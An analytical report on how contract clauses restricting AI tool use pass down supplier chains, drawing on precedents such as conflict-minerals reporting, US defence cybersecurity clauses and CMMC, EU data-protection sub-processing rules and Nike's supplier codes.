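A firm can omit the clause without bad faith. If the machining company orders its plating by email under standard terms from 2019, the AI clause is missing because nobody updated the terms. The plating shop won't notice the omission because it never saw the clause. A buyer higher up could find the gap by asking to see the subcontract's terms, with the prices blacked out.

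Careless copying is harder to spot because the paperwork looks right. Suppose Lockheed Martin bans suppliers from entering its information into AI tools, and the machining company pastes that clause into an order to the shop. If the clause still names Lockheed Martin, the shop may not realise that it covers a drawing with the machining company's name in the corner. If the machining company substitutes its own name, the clause may no longer cover drawings that belong to Lockheed Martin. Copied deadlines also add up. If every firm copies a 72-hour limit for reporting a leak and uses all of it, news from the shop takes three days to reach the machining company, three more to reach the prime contractor and another three to reach the government department. The department learns of the leak after nine days, even though every firm met its deadline.

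A firm that is liable for its suppliers has a reason to ask them for a broader promise than it made itself. The prime contractor promises to keep the department's data out of AI tools. It then asks the machining company to promise that it uses no AI in the work, and the machining company asks the shop to promise that it uses no AI at all. Some prime contractors similarly demanded a "comprehensive audit" for Anthropic's products. A broader promise guards against a supplier that misjudges which data matters, but a shop that can't honestly make it has to refuse the order or sign something false.

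The clause goes no further if the next firm will not accept it. This usually happens when a small company buys a subscription from a large AI provider, because the provider has its own terms and does not negotiate them for one customer.

### How much survives three links

Suppose the duty passes from the prime contractor to the machining company, then to the plating shop, and then to a laboratory that tests the shop's coatings. Suppose also that at each link, the next firm receives the duty, understands it and acts on it 80% of the time. If the links are independent, the laboratory acts on the duty in about half of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

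| Success at each link (illustrative) | After one link | After three links | After five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% |

Nobody has measured these rates for AI clauses, but the table shows how reliable each link in a long chain must be. For the duty to pass through three links 90% of the time, each link would have to pass it on about 97% of the time.

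Real links are not independent. Unreadable wording from the prime contractor will confuse every firm below, so the failures fall in the same chains. The share of chains that survive all three links can range from 40%, if each link breaks a different 20% of chains, to 80%, if the same 20% fail at every link. The success rate at each link probably also falls further down the chain, where firms are smaller and fewer of them have a lawyer, so an average of 80% could combine a strong first link with a weak third one.

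Some firms also receive the same duty from more than one customer. If two of the plating shop's 12 customers each have an independent 50% chance of passing a ban on AI tools down to it, the shop has a 75% chance of receiving at least one ban. Only a customer whose ban reached the shop can enforce it, but if the shop responds by switching off its word processor's assistant, that protects all 12 customers.

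The calculation also treats every lost duty as equally serious. The department loses nothing if the ban never reaches a laboratory that holds only unmarked test pieces, but it loses most of what it wanted from the clause if the ban never reaches a freelancer who translates confidential manuals.

### What first-tier suppliers do with other people's duties

Studies of sustainability rules have examined how duties pass from one tier to the next. Large companies often ask their direct suppliers to meet environmental and labour standards and to demand the same of the next tier. Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues (2015), in *Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains*, call this a "double agency role", because the first-tier supplier acts for the buyer both by complying itself and by getting its own suppliers to comply. From three in-depth case studies in different institutional settings, they concluded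 that buyers need to reward each role separately. Rewarding a supplier only for its own compliance gives it no reason to spend time on its suppliers' compliance.

Whether the first-tier supplier performed its second role depended on its resources, whether the buyer cared about environmental or social matters, how the buyer used its power, and whether the buyer's sustainability and purchasing departments were working towards the same goal. Three cases can show how conflicts between departments arise, but not how common they are. The same conflict could easily arise over AI. A buyer's lawyers may ban AI tools while its purchasing department awards a translation job to whoever promises 200 pages by Monday. The bureau that wins the job then needs freelancers who can work that fast, and it has little reason to ask how they do it.

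*On the riskiness of lower-tier suppliers* (Villena and Gioia, 2018) draws on data from three multinationals with a strong record on sustainability, nine of their first-tier suppliers and 22 lower-tier ones, in the car, electronics, and consumer and pharmaceutical industries. Many of the lower-tier firms dealt with environmental and labour problems only passively, and these firms were the riskiest in the network. Villena and Gioia's 2020 article in Harvard Business Review describes the "cascade" the multinationals had hoped for, in which each tier asks the next for compliance. In practice, according to the BusinessDay reprint, lower-tier suppliers typically knew little about the requirements and had no incentive to comply even if they did know. The multinationals frequently did not know who these suppliers were.

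Since the researchers chose leading companies, less committed buyers probably do worse. The finding that lower-tier suppliers are passive should also apply to AI clauses, because these suppliers have just as little knowledge and incentive to act on them. The finding that they are the riskiest applies less well. Dangerous chemicals and long shifts may well be more common in small, distant factories, but exposure to AI depends on what a firm handles, and a third-tier plating shop may handle nothing confidential.

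### Conflict minerals: questions sent down the chain

Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose what they can find out about the origin of the "conflict minerals" (tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold) in their products. Congress wanted to know whether these came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. A company asks its suppliers, who ask theirs, until somebody can name the smelter that processed the metal. The first reports were due in 2014.

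Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed all the reports, which came from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80% of the companies could not determine the country of origin of their minerals, and only 1% could certify with near certainty that their products were conflict-free. Companies with large, scattered supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. According to a summary in The Journalist's Resource, *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*, the companies had had more than three years to prepare, and spending more on the search did not measurably improve the result. Kim and Davis thought the companies could not be reasonably sure about processes "from which they are three or more steps removed", and did not think they were hiding anything.

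The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its last required review of the rule in October 2024. *Conflict Minerals* (2024) draws on a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023, so its percentages may be off by up to ten points. After a first inquiry, 63% of companies could say something about where their minerals came from, up from 49% in 2015, but most of these could say only that the minerals might have come from the region. Nearly all companies then investigated further, and 62% of those still could not determine the origin. Only 15% could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these reported that the minerals had not.

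The 62% leaves out companies that did not investigate further, so it is not directly comparable with Kim and Davis's figure. Even so, in the tenth year of reporting, most companies that did investigate further could not answer the question Congress had asked.

A buyer who sends an AI questionnaire should expect the kinds of problems these surveys had. Among companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% reported that some had not replied. Some distributors refused because they had not made the product. Other suppliers gave accurate information about everything they sold, including products the customer had never bought. And 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. About 93% of the companies that sent surveys used the same industry template, which saves suppliers from answering the same question in many forms but doesn't help when they lack the information.

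Even Apple, despite its bargaining power, wrote in its latest report that it "cannot always determine" the countries of origin of the minerals in specific parts, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use*. Smelters gave it one combined list of countries for all the material they processed. GAO found that smelters regard the details as commercially sensitive, and some have withdrawn from the industry's audit programmes.

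Smelters are nevertheless where the system works best. GAO calls them a "choke point" because relatively few facilities process the minerals for the whole world, and 79% of companies relied on data from smelter audits. AI has a similar choke point, since a few companies run the models behind many tools. One good inspection of how such a company stores and deletes text could serve thousands of its customers. But it would not reveal whether a translator had pasted in a manual she was forbidden to share, so someone would still have to ask at the bureau.

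An answer should be easier to get from a bureau than from a mine. A smelter melts ore from many sources together, so the origin is lost, but a bureau's owner can ask eight people what they did last week. It is harder to find out which model a website ran on the day they used it, because firms further down the chain hold that information and have no duty to give it to the bureau.

The minerals rule also had effects beyond the companies that filed reports. GAO found no evidence that it had reduced violence in eastern Congo and linked it to a spread of violence around small gold mines, although the SEC disputed some of the findings and methods. The experts and industry representatives GAO interviewed credited the rule with better tracing. In a 2026 letter, two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cited an estimate from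 a 2015 newspaper article of $709 million and six million staff hours spent on compliance, and complained that companies had stopped buying from the region. One Rwandan minister had called the result an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. Reports for 2025 were still due in June 2026, although the SEC was not enforcing some of the due diligence provisions, according to the law firm Skadden's notice *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1, 2026*.

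This kind of avoidance would be easy with AI. If a careful small supplier answers "unknown" and a careless one answers "no", the buyer may drop the careful one, and suppliers would soon learn to answer "no".

### When the next firm is a large AI provider

The translation bureau pays a monthly subscription for its approved tool and accepted the provider's terms by ticking a box. A client's clause requires the bureau to make its own suppliers report leaks within 24 hours, open their premises to inspection and delete the client's text when the job ends. The provider's terms may cover deletion, but the bureau is very unlikely to get the provider to agree to leak reporting and inspections by writing to customer support.

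GSA's March draft would have put many contractors in this position. *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns* (Ramish and Colson, 2026) says that contractors would have to renegotiate with their AI providers, because existing commercial agreements would not satisfy the government's detailed requirements. The June draft was narrower but raised the same difficulty for small firms. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a trade association for small software companies, says that members who build on commercial AI platforms lack the economic power to change the platforms' terms. A typical member has fewer than ten developers and no in-house lawyer. Contractors can't change open-source licences either, and these usually disclaim all responsibility.

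Kramarczyk and Robbins add that an AI provider may have no contract with the government and "may not even know" that it is supporting a federal contract. This is a strong objection to duties that require the provider to know whose text it holds, such as keeping government data apart from other customers' data or warning the right agency before changing a model. But a provider can delete every customer's text after 30 days, and train on none of it, without knowing that some of it is federal, so the objection to those duties is weak. A buyer therefore loses least when its clause asks AI providers for things they can do for all their customers.

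ACT asked GSA to require only "reasonable and practicable steps" to assess and monitor subcontractors. That would be fair to a firm with no bargaining power, but it would leave the agency with whatever risk the provider refuses to accept.

A small firm can't rewrite an AI product's terms, but it can choose a product whose published terms already meet the clause. If no product does, the firm can show the client where the terms fall short and ask it to accept the gaps in writing, or do that job without AI.

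### How banks got terms that others could not

Banks once had a similar problem with cloud computing, and their regulators helped to solve it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the British rules on outsourcing. A bank must ensure that its IT provider discloses developments that could seriously affect the service and cooperates with the regulator. The provider must also give the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises where they need it to check compliance. Providers responded by offering terms written for financial firms. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, funded the research, but the paper bases this point on legal studies from 2018.

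The rules worked because they applied to every bank in the country. A provider could refuse one bank that asked for inspection rights as a favour, but it could not easily refuse them all when none could lawfully buy without those rights. A clause that GSA puts into all its purchases of language models could have a similar effect, and small contractors would benefit if providers offered the new terms on small accounts too. A single manufacturer that writes its own AI exhibit cannot put the same pressure on providers, however firmly it words the flow-down.

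Reed and colleagues also expect providers to resist comparable terms for agentic AI, which takes actions on its own to reach a goal, because nobody can predict well enough what it will do. A provider can keep a promise about where it stores text, but promising that an agent will never send a wrong order would be a gamble.

Regulators can also impose duties on suppliers directly, rather than through contracts. Since 2025, the British Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The supplier then has its own duties, including annual self-assessments and tests, which no bank has to negotiate. Reed and colleagues expect the major AI model companies to become candidates once banks depend on them. Designation suits a handful of very large suppliers and will not reach small ones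 such as translation bureaus.

### How far down the law makes a buyer look

Two bodies of EU law differ on how much a buyer must know about firms it has no contract with. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. Suppose a hospital sends patients' letters to the translation bureau, and the bureau runs them through an online tool. The hospital is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. The bureau is its "processor", and the company behind the tool is a sub-processor.

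The bureau needs the hospital's written authorisation to bring in the tool company. Under Article 28(4), its contract with that company must impose the same data protection obligations that the bureau owes the hospital, and the bureau stays fully liable to the hospital if the company breaks them. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of EU privacy regulators, interprets "the same" as the same in substance, so the tool company's own standard agreement may be enough. But the Board says that a small customer's weak bargaining position does not justify accepting terms that break the law. If the agreement falls short, the bureau must not put the patients' letters into the tool.

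The Board's Opinion 22/2024, from October 2024, covers the rest of the chain. The hospital should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however far down the chain they are and however low the risk. It must also verify that they offer sufficient guarantees, but how deeply it checks depends on the risk. It may start with the bureau's information and ask for more if that looks incomplete or wrong. It does not have to routinely collect every contract along the chain.

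The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, is more selective. Its detailed rules on subcontracting cover only IT services that support a critical or important function, such as payments. The European supervisory authorities drafted an article extending the rules to monitoring the chain of subcontractors behind such a service. The European Commission rejected it in January 2025 because the Act had not given the authorities the power to write it, so the rejection does not show whether monitoring the chain would have reduced risk. The final rules appeared in July without the article.

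| | Data protection law | Financial resilience rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the buyer must be able to name | Every firm that processes the personal data for it | Subcontractors whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of a service behind a critical or important function |
| What passes down by contract | The same obligations in substance | Conditions such as monitoring, security and access for audits |
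| Who looks at the lower tiers | The controller, more deeply where the risk is higher | Mainly the provider, after the bank has assessed whether it can oversee them |

The difference makes sense because the laws are meant to prevent different things. The hospital needs the whole list because any firm that holds a patient's letter can leak it. A bank can ignore the firm that prints its provider's brochures, since a payment system stops only if something it depends on stops.

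A buyer worried about a confidential manual is in a position closer to the hospital's than the bank's. Neither law covers the manual if it contains no personal data and no bank is involved, but the buyer could still ask the bureau to name every freelancer and tool provider that will receive the text, and then check the ones with the weakest terms. A buyer worried about wrong coating measurements would do better to follow the bank's approach and check only firms whose work affects the finished part, including the plating shop and its laboratory but not the company that supplies the shop's word processor.

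## Self-declared compliance: the record of US defence cybersecurity clauses

For about a decade, the US Department of Defense has used a cybersecurity clause that resembles today's AI clauses. It applies to firms that hold the department's sensitive data, and they must include the clause in their contracts with any subcontractor that receives the data. For most of that time, firms have judged their own compliance. The clause is the closest precedent for a self-declared AI duty, and auditors have had time to check some of the declarations.

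### A clause with 110 requirements

The clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the department's supplement to the federal procurement rules. It applies mainly when a supplier handles controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law or government policy requires its holders to protect even though it is not secret. Drawings of military parts are a common example. If the plating shop receives such a drawing with its brackets, the clause should be in its contract. If it receives only the brackets and the name of a commercial coating standard, it probably has no duty under the clause.

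A firm that holds the data must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement them. Some requirements are technical settings, such as locking an idle computer, and others are routines, such as training staff or escorting visitors. Under the clause, a firm must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and may put the data in an outside cloud service only if the service meets a federal security standard.

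The cloud rule already covers some uses of AI, although it doesn't mention AI. Suppose a translator at the translation bureau pastes a chapter of a manual that counts as CUI into a free AI website. The website almost certainly doesn't meet the federal standard, so the bureau has broken the rule.

The flow-down wording avoids two common problems with copied clauses. A contractor must put the clause into the relevant subcontracts, changing only the parties' names, so nobody can weaken it by paraphrasing. A subcontractor also reports an incident straight to the department and then gives its customer the report number, so the department doesn't have to wait while each firm in the chain takes its own 72 hours.

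### How a firm scores itself

At first, a contractor declared its compliance by accepting the contract. From November 30, 2020, the department required firms covered by the clause to calculate a score and enter it in a government database before they could win new work. There was no pass mark, so a firm with a poor score could still win the contract as long as it reported the score and planned to fix the gaps.

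Every firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. Two requirements, on login security and encryption, allow partial credit. A firm without a written security plan cannot complete the assessment. The possible deductions total 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

Suppose the plating shop has a security plan and meets all but five requirements.

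| What the shop lacks | Points lost |
|---|---|
| A second login step, such as a code on a phone | 5 |
| Regular scans for known software flaws | 5 |
| Encryption of the data on laptops and phones | 3 |
| Automatic locking of idle computers | 1 |
| A limit on failed login attempts | 1 |
| Total | 15 |

The owner gives the shop a score of 95, which could easily be too generous. The computers keep activity logs but overwrite them after a week, the rule against private USB sticks is written down but not enforced, and the last security training was four years ago. If an assessor rejected those three items, each worth five points, the score would fall to 80.

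The score also does not measure exposure, so the shop gets the same 95 whether it holds one drawing of a bracket or a thousand drawings of a missile.

### The certification programme and its suspension

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether firms met requirements that already applied to them. After complaints about the programme's cost and complexity, the department simplified it and issued the final version in October 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels, which depend on how sensitive the information is. At every level, the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies.

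| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Planned check | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Continues |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Every three years, by the firm itself or, for defence-related CUI, by an outside assessor | Self-assessment continues; outside assessment suspended |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors every three years | Suspended |

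CMMC introduced a pass mark. A firm with at least 88 points can get a conditional Level 2 certificate if it closes the remaining gaps within 180 days. Each of those gaps must be worth only one point, with one exception for encryption. The plating shop would fail despite its 95 points, because its missing second login step is worth more than one point.

Phase I of CMMC, which relies on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. Phase II would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts from November 10, 2026. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended Phase II but kept the self-assessments. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government certification from current solicitations and, over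 time, from existing contracts. The 110 requirements still apply, and the government still does some assessments itself.

The department set up a task force and asked industry for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform, chief information officer Kirsten Davies told a conference (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). In late October, the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, lists clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II among the options. By the end of that month, the department had approved none of them and had set no new date. As 2026 ends, the system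 again depends mostly on firms' own declarations.

### What auditors found when they looked

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to check whether contractors were protecting CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. The auditors could not use 17, because the contract had expired or involved no CUI, or because the data was kept on government systems. They assessed the other nine and found basic deficiencies, including poor login security, weak passwords, unpatched software and unprotected removable media.

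Nine firms are a small sample, and the auditors did not choose them at random. But the audit appeared more than a year after the deadline for implementing all 110 requirements, and firms with million-dollar contracts can more easily afford security than small subcontractors can. Small firms further down the chain, which nobody had visited, were probably doing no better.

The audit was just as critical of the buyer. Contracting offices did not check contractors' security before awarding contracts, and did not always mark documents that contained CUI or know which contracts involved it. The department therefore could not say how much of its information contractors held. A firm that receives an unmarked drawing may not know that the clause applies to it, even if the data trigger seems precise in the contract.

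In one case, classified information ended up in a contractor's commercial cloud and webmail and stayed unprotected for almost two years. Neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly, although both had a duty to. Reporting clauses are of little use unless the office that receives the reports acts on them.

Later checks found similar problems. The Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all of them in violation of the NIST requirements, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2025, an Inspector General audit found that the department had not properly checked firms before authorising them to certify contractors (Reuters, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*, 2026). One of the audit's recommendations was to verify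 that the certified staff these firms listed actually worked for them (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity*).

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of firms' own scores with government assessors' scores for the same firms, but outsiders cannot make it across the industry because the department keeps individual scores confidential. A lawsuit made one pair of scores public. The Massachusetts company MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, and in July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. The company had met only 22% of the requirements. The case is extreme, since the government sued over it, but it shows how far a self-assessment can be from the truth without the buyer noticing.

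Surveys offer weaker evidence. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two from August 2026, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell to contractors that need to comply. The finding in the title suits both companies, but it is consistent with what auditors found at the firms they visited.

### What it costs and whether suppliers leave

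The official cost estimates cover proving compliance and leave out most of the cost of achieving it. GAO reports that the department's estimates for an assessment range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. CSIS puts the cost of a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2, including the related affirmation, at about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that goes to the assessor, and the rest is mainly the firm's own time and preparation. The department left out the cost of new systems and security staff because contractors should have paid for those by 2017. The Small Business Administration estimates that the total can reach about $594,000.

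The plating shop could find even the lower figure hard to justify. Spread over the three years of a certificate, $102,000 comes to $34,000 a year. If the shop sells $300,000 of defence work a year at a 10% profit, it earns $30,000 from that work and would lose $4,000 a year before paying to fix any gaps. It could raise its prices, but a larger competitor can spread the same cost over many more orders. A newcomer has to spend the money before it has won any contracts.

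Some firms would have paid for checks they did not need. The department expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, but CSIS reports that prime contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not currently require CUI, in case they had to share some later. The prime contractors were being cautious because they are liable if data reaches an unprepared firm. Still, a shop that makes brackets and never receives CUI would pay for a certificate despite having no CUI to protect.

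There were also few assessors. The department had 92 authorised assessment organisations in December 2025, but had estimated in its rule that about 76,600 firms would eventually need outside certification. If each firm needed an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 280 assessments a year. GAO warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. The department's answer was to waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO thought frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

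Davies defended the suspension by citing Small Business Administration reports and saying that CMMC's bureaucracy drove small businesses away from defence work (Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research had suggested that many businesses would leave. Neither account says how many firms have left because of the rules, and GAO's report describes departures as a risk. An earlier GAO review found that the number of small businesses receiving defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020. Most of that fall came before firms had to report scores, and it had other possible causes, such as the government's preference for fewer, larger contracts.

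MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most firms in a survey were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. Redspin, a vendor in the CMMC market, ran the survey, which covered current contractors and so missed firms that had already left.

The comments to the task force complicate the case for the pause. In the 997 responses covered by internal summaries, respondents frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which data to protect, according to Hive Systems, which draws on an investigation by Federal News Network. Some also complained about assessors' fees. But much of the expense came from the 110 requirements themselves, which the suspension left in force. Some requirements have running costs even for a firm that has complied since 2017. The outside assessment would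 have forced a firm that had never complied to pay for what it had already promised to do.

The department also offers free help that can reduce risk directly. The National Security Agency's services include scanning contractors' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and blocking connections to malicious websites. About 1,600 firms were using the agency's services in August 2025, less than 1% of the roughly 200,000 companies in the defence supply base. The plating shop could learn more about its weak points from a free scan than from signing another form, although a scan covers only some of the 110 requirements.

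### When an untrue score becomes fraud

A firm that overstates its security to win government money risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The government must show that the firm knowingly made a false claim for payment, or a false statement that mattered to one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an owner who enters a score of 110 without checking anything could be liable. An honest mistake after a careful assessment is not fraud. A liable firm can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A subcontractor can also be liable if its false statement causes the prime contractor to submit a false claim.

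Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and normally receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, so an employee who knows that a score is false has a strong reason to report it. The Justice Department announced these four settlements in 2025. They resolved allegations, and no court ruled on the firms' liability.

| Firm | What it declared or promised | What the government alleged | Who reported it | Sum |
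|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | A score of 104 | It learned in July 2022 that its score was −142 but corrected it only in June 2023, after a subpoena | A whistleblower | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | A score of 98 for the whole campus | The campus had no single system to score, and a laboratory doing defence work had not run antivirus software | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team | $875,000 |
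| Aero Turbine | To protect data under an Air Force contract | It had not implemented required controls, and it gave a software company in Egypt access to sensitive files | The company itself | $1.75 million, paid with its private-equity owner |
| Swiss Automation | To protect drawings of parts it machined for prime contractors | Its security for the drawings was inadequate | A former employee | $421,234 |

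The government did not have to prove that anyone had stolen data. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* concludes from the first two settlements that a false certification is enough to create liability. This makes the law useful where a contract claim would be weak, since a buyer can rarely show what a missing control cost it.

MORSECORP made its position worse by delaying a correction. Its first score might have been a mistake, but after the consultant's report it knew the true figure and left the old one in the database for almost a year. A firm that finds an error should correct its score at once, even if the new number is embarrassing. Likewise, if the translation bureau's owner has signed a statement that nobody uses AI and then learns about the pasted chapter, she should correct the statement at once.

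Of the four, Swiss Automation is most like the plating shop, because it made parts for prime contractors. But most of these cases began with an insider who understood what the firm had promised. In a shop where the office manager fills in the score alone, nobody else may be able to tell that it is wrong. The law is therefore more likely to catch a false statement at a firm with its own security staff than at one without.

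In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, the lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) expect the suspension to increase contractors' legal risk. Without an outside assessor, the government relies more on the firm's own statement, which it would also use as evidence in a fraud case. An outside assessment could have found an honest owner's mistakes before they became a legal problem.

### Nobody knows whether breaches fell

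No published study shows that DFARS 7012, the self-assessment scores or CMMC has reduced breaches. Auditors have measured whether firms have the required controls, not whether they have fewer breaches as a result. A second login step very likely stops some thefts, since stolen passwords are a common way into a network. But the clause helps only if it leads firms to adopt controls they would not have adopted anyway.

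The number of reported incidents cannot show whether the clauses reduced risk. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Department of Defense, according to the Inspector General's 2019 audit. A later rise could mean more attacks, better detection or more firms obeying the duty to report. A firm that keeps no logs may report nothing because it never detects breaches.

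A better study would compare similar firms before and after an outside assessment, and count intrusions that the government discovered independently. Phase II offered a chance to do this, because firms would have been certified at different times. In 2021 GAO criticised the department for not defining when and how it would analyse data from the programme's pilot. The department later accepted GAO's advice to develop measures of results, but it has not yet published any that show fewer breaches.

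Davis Wright Tremaine reports that in July 2026 the department asked contractors which of the 110 requirements "deliver meaningful risk reduction". The question was sensible but came about eight and a half years after the deadline for implementing all of them. Contractors have an interest in calling expensive requirements useless, so their answers are a poor substitute for data on attacks.

"Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said in September, because an assessment shows a firm's condition on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. She complained that CMMC did nothing to make a manufacturing line more resilient. A plating shop could protect every drawing and still have to stop work if an attacker disabled the computer that controls its plating baths. This gap is means–ends decoupling if the department wants a reliable supply of parts, but less so if it wants to keep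 drawings secret.

The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, supports cutting duplicate paperwork but told the department that nothing can replace third-party verification (The Cyber AB). It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the audits support its view that a firm's own word is not enough. They do not show whether a full assessment of 110 requirements every three years is the best way to check.

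### How far the precedent applies to AI

AI clauses are harder to check than the cybersecurity clause. Assessors of the cybersecurity clause work from the same 110 requirements, though they may disagree about whether a firm meets one, such as keeping its logs properly. No comparable list exists for a firm that only uses AI tools. ISO 42001, the standard that Microsoft accepts, covers how an organisation manages AI, and buyers' own questionnaires differ widely.

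Some AI duties can be written as a single requirement, such as "Do not put our confidential data into an AI tool we have not approved." This is easier to understand than most of the 110 cybersecurity requirements, and a buyer can check it by asking to see the approved tool's settings and talking to a translator. It is much harder for a firm to declare truthfully that it meets vague duties, such as using AI responsibly or overseeing it appropriately, because it cannot tell when it has done enough.

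The cybersecurity clause also has a clearer trigger, in principle, than many AI clauses. It depends on whether a firm has CUI, whereas a firm may not know that a software update has added AI to its email program. But contractors are still complaining in 2026 that the department marks CUI inconsistently, seven years after the Inspector General found the same fault. A buyer that wants a data trigger for AI should first mark its confidential documents, so that a translator working to a deadline doesn't have to guess which manuals are confidential.

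AI use also changes faster than most of the controls on the NIST list. A firm's score from three years ago may still describe its door locks fairly well, but a statement about AI of the same age is a poor guide to the tools its staff use now. An annual affirmation helps only if someone checks the firm's AI use again before signing.

Congress has told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, and named CMMC among the existing frameworks on which the department could build. The instruction is in Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for 2026, the same act that bans DeepSeek from Pentagon work. The framework is meant to address risks such as tampering with training data and theft of the models. The department must write the requirements into its procurement rules, and Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026. The section binds the department,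 so a supplier has a duty under it only once the department has put the requirements into a contract.

The department suspended CMMC's outside assessments a month after the progress report was due. If it added AI requirements to CMMC now, firms would mostly assess themselves against them. Self-assessment is a weak safeguard for a company that stores a valuable model, since a spy could copy years of work in one theft. Such companies can afford outside assessments, and there are far fewer of them than machine shops.

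Section 1513 targets firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so it should not cover the plating shop's writing assistant or a translator's use of a public website. The cloud rule in DFARS 7012 would still forbid the translator from pasting a manual that contains CUI into that website. To prevent such pasting, the department would first have to mark the manual, and the bureau would then have to tell its translators what the marking means.

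## Codes of conduct and employment clauses: when practice changed

Nobody has shown whether the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause reduced breaches, but there is better evidence on labour standards. Since the 1990s, many large companies have made their suppliers accept a code of conduct, a list of rules on matters such as pay, working hours and safety. Researchers have obtained inspection records from some of these companies, and order records from a few. Inspection alone usually changed little. Suppliers changed more when a buyer helped them fix the cause of a problem, or when somebody kept enforcing a specific duty whose results were easy to see.

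### What inspections achieved at Nike's suppliers

Nike wrote its code of conduct in 1992, after years of criticism over low wages and poor conditions in its suppliers' factories. Every supplier had to sign the code and post it in the factory, and Nike eventually employed 90 people in 21 countries to check compliance. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) analysed Nike's records on more than 800 factories in 51 countries.

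Nike measured compliance in two ways, with conflicting results. Its most thorough inspection took about 48 hours, spread over several days, and produced a score out of 100. Among the 117 factories inspected a second time, the average score rose from 64 to 70. Nike's local compliance managers also graded each factory from A to D, using everything they had learned from inspections and visits. Of the 763 factories with at least two grades, 22% improved, 42% stayed the same and 36% got worse.

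One explanation, from Nike's own compliance staff, is that factories had learned to do well in the inspection. Nike announced it beforehand and relied heavily on company records, so a factory could tidy its documents and coach its workers. The local managers saw more of what happened on ordinary days. If that is right, part of the rise in scores reflected better paperwork rather than better conditions. But the managers may also have become stricter graders over the years, which would make conditions look worse than they were.

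The study has no comparison group, because every supplier was under the code. Conditions might have deteriorated further without the code. The data also came from a single company, which had an interest in looking good, although the results were unflattering.

Factories that Nike's staff visited more often had higher scores, even when the researchers left out visits by compliance staff. Visits by production and quality specialists seemed to make the difference. The researchers learned in interviews that some of these specialists were helping factories reorganise their work. A factory that schedules its orders better needs less overtime, and one that has trained its workers well has a reason to treat them decently so that they stay.

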